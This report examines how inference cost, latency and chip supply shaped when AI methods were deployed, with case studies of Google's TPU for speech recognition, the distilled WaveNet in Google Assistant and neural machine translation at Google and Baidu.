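# Inference Cost and the Deployment of AI Capabilities

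## What it costs to run a trained model, and why that limits products

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model does its task well enough. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, such as transcribing a recording, translating a sentence or writing a reply. The developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference every time somebody uses the product.

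A method can therefore be affordable to demonstrate but too expensive to offer in a product. A laboratory that tests a new technique on ten thousand questions pays for ten thousand answers and can wait a minute for each one. A search engine or phone assistant has to answer hundreds of millions of people, most of whom pay nothing and expect an immediate reply. The deployment lag, which is the time between the first public demonstration of a capability and its wide availability in a product, can last years. The cost of inference is one possible explanation for it.

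### Serving cost and price

Serving cost is what a provider spends on hardware, energy and staff to answer a request. Hardware is usually the largest part. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that owning one Nvidia A800, a graphics processor (GPU) built for data centres, costs about $0.79 an hour. The purchase price, spread over three years, makes up $0.64 of that, and electricity $0.08. The estimate leaves out the surrounding server, the network and labour. Cloud companies rent out comparable chips for $2.82 to $5.64 an hour. Whether owned or rented, a chip costs almost as much idle as busy, so the cost of one answer depends heavily on how many answers the chip produces in an hour.

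The price a provider charges can be far above or below the cost of serving a model. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed that serving its V3 and R1 models cost $87,072 a day, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour, against a theoretical daily revenue of $562,027, according to The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. Actual revenue was much lower because DeepSeek charged for only some of its services, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. A high price is therefore weak evidence that a method is expensive to run, and a free product may still cost its owner a lot.

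*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) reported that the cumulative cost of running language models had grown to match their initial training cost, and in some cases to exceed it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of this went to serving customers. The two findings are compatible because Erdil compares the cost of running a model with the cost of training that same model, whereas a research budget also covers experiments and models not yet on sale.

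### Three limits on release

A company can release a method widely only if it meets three conditions, the serving limits:

- Latency: the wait for an answer is no longer than users of that product tolerate.
- Cost: serving a request costs less than the request is worth to the provider, whether through fees, advertising or customers who stay.
- Chips: the number of requests per second at the busiest time, multiplied by the chip-seconds each one takes, is no more than the number of chips the company can assign to the product.

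Failing one of them is enough to stop a wide release, but a company can still sell an expensive method to a few customers at a high price.

For a language model, latency follows from the way the model writes. It produces text one token at a time, a token being about three quarters of an English word, and so

latency ≈ time to first token + number of output tokens × time per output token.

If the first token takes half a second and each of the 499 tokens after it takes 0.02 seconds, a 500-token answer takes about 10.5 seconds. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) measures the time to first token starting when the request is sent, so it includes any time spent in a queue. A crowded service is therefore slow to produce the first token even when its chips work fast once they start. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues,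 2026) examined 6.12 billion requests to one commercial platform and found that the time to first token grew with the length of the user's input, while total time rose in proportion to the length of the output and hardly depended on the input.

Chatbots stream their text, so a user can start reading long before the answer is complete. The words then need to arrive at least as fast as the user reads, which is the standard *SARA* (2026) sets for the time per token. A person reading 240 words a minute reads about five tokens a second, which is slow for current hardware. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and if that working is hidden, the user has nothing to read until it is finished. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) therefore measures the time to the first *visible* token. At 0.02 seconds per token, 5,000 hidden tokens mean a blank screen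 for 100 seconds.

How long users will wait depends on the product, and the evidence is mixed even for chatbots. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used 324,029 conversations on a French government site that compares chatbots, where congestion at the model providers slowed some answers for reasons unrelated to their content. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange reduced the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, with most of the loss in the slowest fifth of waits. In a laboratory study, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people behaved much the same whether the assistant took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin responding, although 81.5% of them noticed the delay at 20 seconds. But they had assigned tasks to finish, whereas a visitor to a website can leave. Users are less patient in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating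 Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of the 54 participants liked the virtual characters that replied after 1.5 seconds best, and 33 disliked those that took 6.5 seconds.

In the short run, the chip limit is separate from the cost limit, because a company with plenty of money still has to wait for factories and data centres. Over several years, the two may amount to the same limit. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the company's success as dependent on access to it.

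### Why providers answer requests in batches

A chip that handles one request at a time wastes nearly all of its capacity. To write a token it must first read the model's parameters from memory and then do arithmetic with them, and the reading takes far longer. For a small model on a single chip, Erdil gives the time per token as the larger of two quantities:

reading time = *p* × *N* / *B*, and arithmetic time = 2 × *N* × *b* / *C*.

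Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the bytes the chip can read per second, *C* the operations it can do per second, and *b* the batch size, the number of requests processed together. Only the arithmetic time grows with *b*. An Nvidia H100 can at best read 3.3 trillion bytes and do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. For a model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, it takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one request. About 300 requests can therefore share one reading before arithmetic becomes the slower step, and the cost of the chip's time is then split among them.

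In practice, unlike in this simple case, sharing slows responses. Requests arrive at different moments, so early ones may have to wait for later ones. A large model runs on several chips, which must exchange more data as the batch grows. The chips must also read a separate record of the conversation, the key-value cache, for each request. *SnowballCost* (2026) shows that reading the cache takes a growing share of the work as answers get longer, so batching saves less on long answers than on short ones.

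*GPU-to-Grid* (2026) gives throughput, the number of tokens a machine produces per second, as batch size divided by the time between tokens. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, raising the number of simultaneous requests to one medical model from 8 to 128 cut the time to finish 2,993 requests from 1,387 seconds to 378 and lowered the cost. But each user's text arrived at 7 tokens per second instead of 31, and the first token took 0.61 seconds instead of 0.12.

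A tight latency limit therefore raises cost. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* describes a Google application whose developers required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, an ordinary processor reached only 42% of its maximum throughput, and a GPU 37%. Google's engineers had expected developers to accept larger batches, but many preferred faster replies.

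Batching also saves money only when there are enough requests to fill the batches. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) ran Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on the same pair of chips at different loads. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second. A method launched cautiously to a few users can therefore look many times more expensive than it would be at full scale.

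### Ways of cutting the cost

Some savings come from the hardware and the arithmetic. *Special-purpose chips* leave out everything a neural network does not need. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in service since 2015, ran neural networks 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and GPUs of its day. *Quantization* stores and multiplies the model's numbers at lower precision, for example as 8-bit integers, which take less memory to read and less energy to multiply. Erdil calculated that a million tokens from Meta's Llama 3 70B cost $0.70 with 16-bit parameters, $0.37 with 8-bit and $0.23 with 4-bit.

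Other techniques change the model. In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller or faster model to imitate the output of a larger one. The developer then serves users with the new model, usually with some loss of quality, and runs the large one only to produce training examples. In a *mixture of experts*, only part of the network runs for each token. Mixtral, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token. This reduces the computation accordingly, but the chips must still hold all the parameters in memory.

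The remaining techniques change how the provider serves a request. *Caching* reuses earlier work, such as a complete answer to a repeated question or the processed form of a prompt that many requests share. Reusing a processed prompt shortens the time to first token, especially for long inputs. Reusing a complete answer costs almost nothing, but Chen and colleagues found that the same text won 57% of decisive blind votes when users watched it appear and 29% when a cache displayed it at once. *Speculative decoding* has a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass, keeping those that fit its own probabilities. The output is statistically the same as the large model's, and by Erdil's calculations the method doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at roughly the same cost per token. *Routing* sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one. If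 the small model costs a tenth as much and can handle 80% of the traffic, the average cost falls by 72%, provided that the router correctly identifies the easy requests.

### A worked example

Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day with 500 output tokens each, and serving a million tokens costs $10. These figures are illustrative, but the length is realistic, since the traffic that Nixon and colleagues studied averaged about 412 output tokens per request. The service generates 500 billion tokens a day, which costs $5 million, or about $1.8 billion a year. Now suppose researchers get much better answers by having the model attempt every request 64 times and keeping the best attempt, a form of test-time compute (extra computation used on a single question). The cost rises to $320 million a day, or about $117 billion a year.

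| | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per request | $0.005 | $0.32 |
| Cost per day | $5 million | $320 million |
| Cost per year | about $1.8 billion | about $117 billion |
| Chips in constant use, if the whole cost is rent at $2 an hour | about 104,000 | about 6.7 million |

Making 64 attempts affects the three limits differently. Latency barely changes because the attempts can run in parallel. If the model instead spent the same 32,000 tokens on one chain of reasoning, at 50 tokens a second, the user would wait almost eleven minutes. The cost limit depends on the request, since spending 32 cents may well be worthwhile for an engineer's question but isn't for one about tomorrow's weather. The chip limit prevents the provider from offering the method to everyone, whatever price it charges, unless it already owns millions of spare chips. A provider would probably offer 64 attempts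 to a few paying customers and one attempt to everyone else. These figures will also become outdated quickly because the cost of a given level of ability falls over time, and a 64-fold fall would return the yearly bill to its original level.

### The thesis and its rivals

The thesis to be tested is that serving limits, not research results, decide when companies deploy AI methods. Zhuang and colleagues come close to this view when they call the cost of inference the "primary bottleneck" to the spread of language models. If the thesis is right, we would expect companies to hold back a method while it is too slow or expensive to run, release it first in small or paid versions, and deploy it widely soon after its running cost drops, without much change in the method itself.

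Several things other than cost could explain a delayed release, and each would leave different evidence. The method may not be good enough. Zhuang and colleagues treat quality as a separate requirement, since a fast and cheap medical model is useless if its answers fall below clinical standards. If quality is the obstacle, release should follow a gain in accuracy, even at constant cost. If safety is the obstacle, a company that could afford to serve everybody will still admit only users it has vetted. If the obstacle is legal, release dates should differ between countries where the chips and the costs are the same. If a large company fears for its reputation, it might wait while a newcomer with higher costs goes ahead. Customers can also take years to reorganise their work around a tool that is already on sale, and if that is the cause, the provider should have capacity to spare.

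Timing alone does not distinguish these explanations. Engineers work hardest to cut the cost of methods their employer already wants to ship. Google, for example, designed, built and deployed its first TPU within 15 months of deciding it needed one. A fall in cost just before a launch may mean that cost was the obstacle, or only that the company had already decided to launch and its engineers then cut the cost. Better evidence is whether the company offered the method in some smaller, slower or more expensive form while it was still costly to run. The chip limit is also partly a matter of choice. A company that gives most of its computing to research, as Anthropic did in early 2026, may be short of chips for a product only because it prefers to use them for research.

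## Speech recognition and synthetic speech at Google, 2013 to 2017

In the early 2010s Google began replacing the older statistical methods in its speech products with neural networks. In both speech recognition, which turns a recording into text, and speech synthesis, which turns text into a spoken voice, its researchers had a network that beat the older technology but needed too many processors, or too much time per answer, for wide release. Google solved the problem with a new chip for recognition and mainly with a new kind of model for synthesis.

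### Recognition on ordinary processors

A speech recogniser of that period took a short slice of the recording every 10 milliseconds and estimated which speech sound it contained. A neural network did this more accurately than the older statistical model, but it had to run 100 times for every second of speech. *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs* (Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao, 2011) reported that a straightforward version of such a network took 3.89 seconds to process one second of speech on an ordinary processor (CPU). Quantization to 8-bit integers, with processor instructions suited to them, cut this to 0.47 seconds. In a test of a complete recogniser on 27,400 spoken queries and messages, the slowest tenth took at least 2.91 times as long to process as to say before quantization, and at least 0.90 times as long after it. The word error rate stayed at about 15%.

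A speech recogniser has to keep up with the speaker, or the user waits after every sentence. Google's engineers met this latency limit without new hardware. In *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (August 2012), Vanhoucke announced that the latest version of Android, Google's phone operating system, recognised speech with a neural network and that the new method made over 20% fewer errors. Neural speech recognition was in a mass-market product three years before Google had a special chip for it.

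### The 2013 projection

The cost problem arose with the next model. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said in *Stanford AI Club* (2025), a recorded talk, that his colleagues had built a recogniser with a much lower error rate than the one in service but had not released it. Dean reasoned that people would use better recognition more. He estimated that if 100 million of them talked to their phones for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its number of computers to run the model on CPUs, which its data centres used at the time.

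The calculation has a simple form:

processors needed ≈ users × seconds of speech per user per day × processor-seconds per second of speech ÷ 86,400,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With 100 million users, 180 seconds each and a recogniser that only just keeps up with the speaker, it gives about 208,000 processors busy day and night. The real number would have been higher, since people don't spread their talking evenly over 24 hours and a more accurate network is usually a larger one. But the result is proportional to each input, and Dean called his inputs "random numbers".

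Other accounts of the projection differ. The research paper on the chip, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), dates it to 2013 and also gives a doubling. Conference slides from August 2017, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), give two to three times the whole fleet if Google used only CPUs. *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024) quotes Dean as speaking of hundreds of millions of users, while Data Center Dynamics wrote of more than a billion. The Register's *Revealed* (2017) estimated the cost of doubling at perhaps $15 billion, assuming 15 major sites at about $1 billion each. Although the number of users varies tenfold between these accounts, their conclusion hardly changes, so the projection is best read as a rough estimate that the extra computing would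 be far too expensive for a free feature.

### The design of the Tensor Processing Unit

Google had considered special chips for its data centres since 2006. According to Jouppi and colleagues, it had decided against them because the few programs that could use them ran almost for free on spare capacity. That capacity could not absorb a doubling of demand, so Google set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. The first TPU was running in its data centres in 2015, about 15 months after work began. To save time, the engineers put the chip on a card that plugs into an existing server and left out many power-saving features, so at a tenth of its full load the TPU still drew 88% of its full power.

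A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights and adds up the products, so a chip for running networks mostly needs to multiply and add. The core of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 units, 65,536 in all. In each cycle, a unit can multiply two 8-bit integers and add the result to a running total. At 700 million cycles a second, the grid can do about 92 trillion operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately. Each chip of the Nvidia K80, a GPU of the same period, can do 2.8 trillion.

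Google could fit so many multipliers on the TPU because each one is small. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. The multipliers also pass numbers directly to their neighbours, which avoids reading and writing memory at every step. Low precision had already made speech recognition fast enough on CPUs in 2011, and the TPU applied the same idea with far more multipliers.

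The gain in practice depended on the network. Jouppi and colleagues timed six applications that made up 95% of the work on TPUs. On average, weighted by use, a TPU was 29 times as fast as a CPU and 15 times as fast as a GPU. It was 71 times as fast as the CPU on one application, but only 3.5 and 1.2 times as fast on the two recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. On those two, the chip spent most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Google's speech researchers were adopting recurrent networks in those years, so the average probably overstates how much the chip sped up speech recognition.

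### Throughput under a 7-millisecond limit

These comparisons already include a limit on response time, which favoured the TPU. For the application with the 7-millisecond limit mentioned earlier, Jouppi and colleagues measured how many requests each chip could handle with and without the limit:

| Chip | Batch size under the limit | Requests per second under the limit | Highest requests per second | Share kept |
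|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 16 | 5,482 | 13,194 | 42% |
| GPU | 16 | 13,461 | 36,465 | 37% |
| TPU | 200 | 225,000 | 280,000 | 80% |

Without the limit, the TPU handled 7.7 times as many requests as the GPU. With it, the TPU handled 16.7 times as many.

The response-time limit mattered more than peak speed because it ruled out the large batches that a chip needs to reach its peak. The GPU needed 8.3 milliseconds with a batch of 64, so it had to run batches of 16 and lost almost two thirds of its throughput. CPUs and GPUs also have many features, such as caches, that speed up the typical request but not the slowest 1%, to which the limit applies. The TPU lacks these features and its run time is predictable, so engineers can load it close to the limit.

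Small changes in the latency limit make a large difference. If the application in the table had allowed 10 milliseconds, the GPU could have run at full throughput and the TPU's lead would have been less than half as large. The developers of another application asked for 10 milliseconds in 2014 and tightened that to 7 when they moved to the TPU. Jouppi and colleagues did not identify the application in the table as speech, so the table shows the effect of a strict limit in general but does not give the cost of voice search.

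### Whether cost delayed better recognition

Data Center Dynamics reported in 2017 that the projected level of voice use "didn't exactly come to pass" and that Google had explored doing more recognition on the phones themselves. Other products used the chips instead. When Google announced the TPU in May 2016, it named uses including search ranking, Street View and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Translation followed later that year. Andy Swing, an engineer on the project, told Gartenberg that the team had expected to build fewer than 10,000 TPUs and ended up building more than 100,000.

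The projection is therefore good evidence of why Google built the chip, but it doesn't reliably show what speech recognition would have cost. It assumed that only usage would grow and that the model, the processor and the place of computation would stay the same. Engineers can change all three, and in 2011 they had made recognition three times faster on existing CPUs. Such forecasts assume that nobody finds a cheaper method, so they tend to overestimate what a company eventually pays.

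Cost did not stop the first neural recogniser from reaching users in 2012, but it probably delayed the better one. Dean linked the unreleased model directly to his calculation, and poor quality cannot explain the delay, because the model made far fewer errors than the one in service. *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015) announced more accurate neural models in September 2015, the same year that TPUs entered the data centres. The timing suggests that TPUs helped but does not prove it. Part of the saving may have come from the models themselves, since the post's subtitle describes them as "faster and more accurate".

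The argument from cost also has a gap, because Google could have launched the better model at the existing level of use and added machines as use grew, without having to serve 100 million people for three minutes a day at release. Its engineers worried about a feature becoming too popular to withdraw and too expensive to keep running, which the 2017 slides call a "success-disaster". On that reading, the expected cost of heavy use held the model back, and a smaller or paid release might have been possible, though none of the accounts mentions one.

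### WaveNet: one sample at a time

With synthetic speech, the obstacle was the time each answer took, and buying more processors would not have removed it. Most products of the time built sentences by joining short clips of one actor's recorded voice. In September 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a method that generates the sound wave itself. Van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, trained a network to predict each audio sample (one measurement of the sound wave) from all the samples before it:

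p(x) = p(x<sub>1</sub>) × p(x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>) × p(x<sub>3</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) × …

WaveNet generates speech one audio sample at a time, drawing each from probabilities calculated from the samples before it. It does this 16,000 times for each second of audio. Listeners rated its speech 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness on average, compared with 3.86 for the best older system in the same test.

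During training, a chip can process all the positions in a recording at once because the recording is already complete, but during generation the network must finish each sample before it can begin the next. DeepMind later recalled that early versions took hours to produce one second of sound. A more efficient version, which stored intermediate results, still generated only 172 samples a second on an Nvidia P100 GPU. DeepMind wanted improved audio for its products, with 24,000 samples a second, so each second of speech would have taken about 140 seconds to generate.

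More GPUs would have let Google produce more sentences at once, but each sentence would have taken just as long. A smaller network could run in real time, but its speech quality was severely degraded. Google could in principle have used the slow version for recordings made in advance, at about 140 hours of GPU time per hour of narration, but not for a voice assistant.

### Distillation and the launch in Google Assistant

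Van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel WaveNet*, solved the problem by distillation, with the original network as the teacher and a second, faster one as the student. The student starts from a string of random noise, z, as long as the audio it has to produce, and computes each audio sample as

x<sub>t</sub> = z<sub>t</sub> × s(z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>t−1</sub>) + μ(z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>t−1</sub>).

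The network calculates the scale s and the shift μ from earlier noise, not earlier audio. All the noise is available at the start, so a GPU can compute every sample at once. The final system uses four such networks in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as its input.

Training the student directly on recordings would be slow, because it would have to work backwards from each recording to the noise, one sample at a time. The teacher removes that step. The student produces some audio and the teacher calculates how probable it is, which is fast because the audio is already complete. Training then reduces the difference between the two distributions:

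difference = H(student, teacher) − H(student).

The first term is small when the teacher assigns high probability to the student's audio. The second, the entropy of the student's output, rewards variety. Without it, the student would learn to produce only the most probable sound, which is near silence. The researchers added other terms, including one that matches the energy at each frequency to that of human speech, to keep the student from producing whispered speech.

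In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean said that he and his colleagues had already developed distillation because a set of about 50 image models worked better together than a single model but was impractical to serve.

On the same type of GPU, the student generated more than 500,000 samples a second, nearly 3,000 times as many as the teacher and about 20 times faster than real time. Listeners scored both at 4.41, compared with 4.19 for the older system, which joined recorded clips. A student with one network instead of four scored 4.21, so most of the improvement over the older system depended on the extra computation.

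On 4 October 2017, 13 months after the original paper, Google began using WaveNet for the US English and Japanese voices of Google Assistant. Van den Oord and Walters (2017), in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant*, reported that it needed 50 milliseconds to create a second of speech and was the first product on Google's latest TPUs. They gave these listening scores:

| Voice | Best older system | WaveNet |
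|---|---|---|
| US English I | 4.186 | 4.347 |
| US English II | 4.089 | 4.314 |
| US English, third party | 3.418 | 3.966 |
| Japanese | 4.072 | 4.236 |

Human speech scored 4.667, so the new version of the first voice closed about a third of the gap.

Running speed best explains when Google deployed WaveNet. Van den Oord and Walters wrote that the 2016 model was "too computationally intensive to work in consumer products". Fortune (2017) gave the same reason but relied on their post. The listening test is better evidence, because the slow original and the faster distilled version scored the same, so distillation's gain was in speed. That gain did not depend on the new chips, since the researchers had measured it on a GPU.

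In those 13 months, the team also raised the audio quality from 16,000 samples a second at 8 bits each to 24,000 at 16 bits, which van den Oord and colleagues credit with lifting the original model's score from 4.21 to 4.41. Google's older system scored 4.19 in the 2017 test, so the 2016 prototype might have sounded hardly better, although scores from separate tests are only roughly comparable. The team also says that fitting the model into Google's production systems, with their demands on latency and reliability, took as much effort as the research. A fast WaveNet in September 2016 would therefore probably still have needed some months of work before launch. Even with that work, a model that took 140 seconds to generate each second of speech could not have been used in a conversational product.

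## Neural machine translation, 2014 to 2026

Google Translate launched in 2006. By late 2016 it had more than 500 million monthly users and translated 140 billion words a day but earned almost nothing, according to *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a magazine article about the service's switch to neural networks. Google has changed its translation method several times since then, and each new method had to be fast and cheap enough for a free product.

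### From phrases to sentences

For its first ten years, Google Translate used phrase-based translation. The program cut a sentence into short phrases, looked each one up in a huge table compiled from existing translations, and joined the results. Because it handled the phrases largely independently, it often lost the sentence's grammar.

In September 2014, three papers, one of them from Google, showed that a single neural network could translate whole sentences. In these sequence-to-sequence models, an encoder converts the source sentence into lists of numbers. A decoder then generates the translation one word at a time, much as WaveNet generates audio samples, except that the probability of each word depends on the source sentence as well as the words already generated.

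Google's first model had to carry the whole sentence in a memory of fixed size, and it worked badly on sentences longer than about seven words. Attention, another idea from 2014, removed this weakness. Before writing each word, the decoder gives every source position t a score s<sub>t</sub>, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the encoder's outputs x<sub>t</sub>:

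p<sub>t</sub> = exp(s<sub>t</sub>) ÷ (exp(s<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(s<sub>M</sub>)), and a = p<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>M</sub>x<sub>M</sub>.

The average, a, is dominated by the source words that matter most for the next word of the translation, however long the sentence is.

*Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (Schuster, 2017), a set of slides by the engineer who led the project, dates the project's start to September 2015 and its first launch, from Chinese to English, to September 2016. The slides give an expected time of three years and an actual time of 13.5 months. The 13.5 months fit the launch of eight more languages in November 2016 better than the September launch, unless work began in August 2015, as an Engineers Australia article reports from Schuster's remarks to the newspaper The Australian.

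In March 2016 the engineers compared the new system with the old one on English to French, using BLEU, the standard score for how closely a translation matches human ones. The neural system scored seven points higher. The Translate team had not gained half as much in the previous four years, and its director, Macduff Hughes, stopped all work on the old system within weeks.

The network was also far too slow. In February it had taken ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. To find out how much delay people would accept, the team deliberately slowed translations for a small share of users, as Lewis-Kraus reports. Users did not notice when a translation took two or five times as long as usual, but they did notice when it took eight times as long. For languages with heavy traffic, such as French and Chinese, the team would accept almost no slowdown, since users could switch to a competitor.

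Engineers Australia also quotes Schuster as saying that at ten seconds a sentence Google would not have had enough machines for a billion users. As a rough estimate, suppose that each sentence occupies one machine for as long as the user waits. At ten seconds per ten-word sentence, translating 140 billion words a day would keep about 1.6 million machines busy around the clock. Two months of work cut the time to about 0.2 seconds a sentence, which lowers the estimate to about 32,000 machines. Batching would lower both estimates. The first launch, Chinese to English, handled about 18 million of more than a billion translations a day, so if those were of average length, it needed only about 600 machines on the same assumptions.

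### Quantizing a recurrent network

Schuster attributed the faster translations to better algorithms and to the TPU, Google's inference chip, which multiplies 8-bit integers. The network therefore had to run at low precision. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google’s Neural Machine Translation System*, explain why this was hard. Their network had eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers, all recurrent, and it kept two kinds of running total, one passed from word to word and the other from layer to layer. A small rounding error in a running total affects every later step, so errors can build up over a long sentence. The team dealt with this in four steps:

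1. *Clip the totals during training.* Training used full precision, but the program replaced any total above a limit δ with δ and any total below −δ with −δ. The limit started at 8 and shrank to 1, so the network learned to work with totals between −1 and 1. The program also kept the final scores of candidate words between −25 and 25.
2. *Store the weights as 8-bit integers.* After training, the program divided each row of weights by its largest absolute value, s, multiplied by 127 and rounded: integer weight = round(weight ÷ s × 127). A row of 0.50, −0.20 and 0.03, for example, becomes 127, −51 and 8, with s = 0.50 kept separately to restore the scale.
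3. *Store the totals as 16-bit integers.* Sixteen bits divide the range from −1 to 1 into steps of about 0.00003. Eight bits would give steps of about 0.008, and errors of that size would accumulate.
4. *Mix the precisions when running.* The TPU multiplied the large tables of weights, which is most of the work, with 8-bit integers. It did the smaller operations with 16-bit integers. Attention and the final conversion of scores into probabilities stayed at full precision.

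Clipping did no harm. The training error was even slightly lower with it, perhaps because the limits discouraged the network from fitting its examples too closely. Wu and colleagues then translated 6,003 English sentences into French on three kinds of hardware:

| Hardware | Total time | Average per sentence | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CPUs, full precision | 1,322 s | 0.22 s | 31.20 |
| The same machine with one GPU, full precision | 3,028 s | 0.50 s | 31.20 |
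| The same machine with one TPU, mostly 8-bit and 16-bit | 384 s | 0.06 s | 31.21 |

Low precision cost nothing in BLEU, and the TPU was 3.4 times as fast as the CPUs.

The GPU came last for two reasons. Its theoretical advantage was small, since the two CPUs together could do more than two thirds as much arithmetic. The decoder also used beam search, which keeps several candidate translations, typically 8 to 12, extends each by a word and drops the weakest. Google's program moved data between the GPU and the CPUs at every step of this search and did not fully use the GPU's arithmetic units. A program that ran the whole search on the GPU might have done better.

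The 50-fold gain, from ten seconds to 0.2, compares an early version with the launch version and includes every improvement to the software and hardware. The 3.4-fold gain in this table compares the same finished model on two kinds of chip. Dividing the first by the second, which gives about 15, isn't a valid estimate of the gain from software, because the 50-fold gain is in one user's wait and the table gives averages over a large job. In another CPU test, Wu and colleagues reported an average of 0.21 seconds per sentence with 16 sentences running together. Each batch therefore took more than three seconds, and a user would have waited about that long for a translation that used 0.21 seconds of machine time.

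### Other explanations for the delay

The engineers thought speed was decisive. Zhifeng Chen, one of the first three people on the project, told Lewis-Kraus that without TPUs it "definitely wasn't going to work", and his colleague Yonghui Wu spent two months with a hardware engineer getting the chips to run the model. Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, Google's launch announcement, also credited TPUs with meeting the product's strict latency requirements. But they wrote that neural translation had not previously been "fast or accurate enough", so they considered accuracy an obstacle too.

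In 2014 and 2015, neural translation networks had fixed vocabularies and failed on rare words, and they sometimes left out part of the sentence. Google's engineers handled rare words by splitting them into common pieces, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud". A network that used these pieces scored 38.95 BLEU on an English–French test and took 0.21 seconds per sentence, compared with 38.01 BLEU and 1.05 seconds for one that spelled out every letter. To reduce omissions, the engineers made the search favour translations that covered the whole source sentence and removed its bias toward short ones. These two changes to the search raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on another test.

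Bilingual raters then scored the finished system from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64. Google's claim that the network reduced errors by 60% rests on this kind of comparison:

reduction = (new score − old score) ÷ (human score − old score).

The 60% figure means the network closed 60% of the gap to human translators on isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, not that it made 60% fewer mistakes.

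Poor quality can explain much of the delay in the 18 months before March 2016. It is a weaker explanation for the next six months, because the network had already beaten the old system by a wide margin, although the team still had many quality problems to fix, including a model that suddenly began dropping every number from its translations.

Training was another possible bottleneck. Training a basic English–French model on a public collection of 36 million sentence pairs took about six days on 96 GPUs, and Google's own collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger. Yet the team received 2,000 more GPUs within ten days of deciding to ask for them, so training hardware was not scarce once managers supported the project. Training probably limited quality and slowed later launches more than it delayed the first. Schuster reports that a week on about 100 GPUs used only 15% of the available English–French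 data, and that Google did not have 97 languages running on the new system until August 2017.

Google's priorities also affected the timing. Only three people worked on the system until March 2016, compared with more than 30 in April. Hughes had guessed in February that the system might take three years. Google might have launched it sooner if it had assigned the larger team a year earlier.

The strongest evidence against cost as the general explanation comes from Baidu, the Chinese search company. Baidu launched a neural system for Chinese–English translation on 20 May 2015, according to He (2015), *Baidu Translate*, a summary of a talk by a Baidu researcher. That was eight months after the papers and 16 months before Google's launch. Baidu combined the network with its older statistical system and also released a version that ran on phones without an internet connection. Baidu's engineers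 had the same problems as Google's, according to 中新网's *吴华博士讲解百度机器翻译技术*, a Chinese news report on a talk by Wu Hua, who led Baidu's language research. They used features of the statistical system to handle rare words and omissions, made decoding tens of times faster with better algorithms, and compressed the model 70-fold for phones.

Baidu's launch shows that neural translation could be deployed without a special chip, but only after a large cut in running time. This supports the view that serving limits mattered but contradicts the idea that Google had to wait for TPUs. Baidu also faced less demand, handling over 100 million requests a day in late 2016, about a tenth of Google's number. Its service may have been slower too. A Google engineer claimed that it timed out on longer inputs, though Baidu said no user had reported this.

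Google could probably have launched a smaller network or a hybrid like Baidu's in 2015 or early 2016. It chose instead to wait until a large network could completely replace the old system for each language pair. Speed was the main known obstacle to launching that network between March and September 2016. Better quality also increased the load. Schuster reports that daily English–Korean translations on Android rose by 75% in six months. Jeff Dean had predicted the same effect for speech recognition.

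### A decoder chosen for speed

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a network that uses attention instead of recurrent layers. It soon replaced recurrent networks in most language research. By 2020 Google Translate was using a transformer encoder but still had a recurrent decoder (Caswell and Liang, *Recent Advances in Google Translate*, 2020).

A translation model's encoder and decoder affect latency differently. The encoder processes the source sentence once, and a transformer encoder can process all its words at the same time. The decoder runs once for every word it writes. Each time, a transformer decoder consults all the earlier words of the translation, while a recurrent decoder updates a fixed-size memory. Caswell and Liang described the recurrent decoder as much faster in use but gave no figure.

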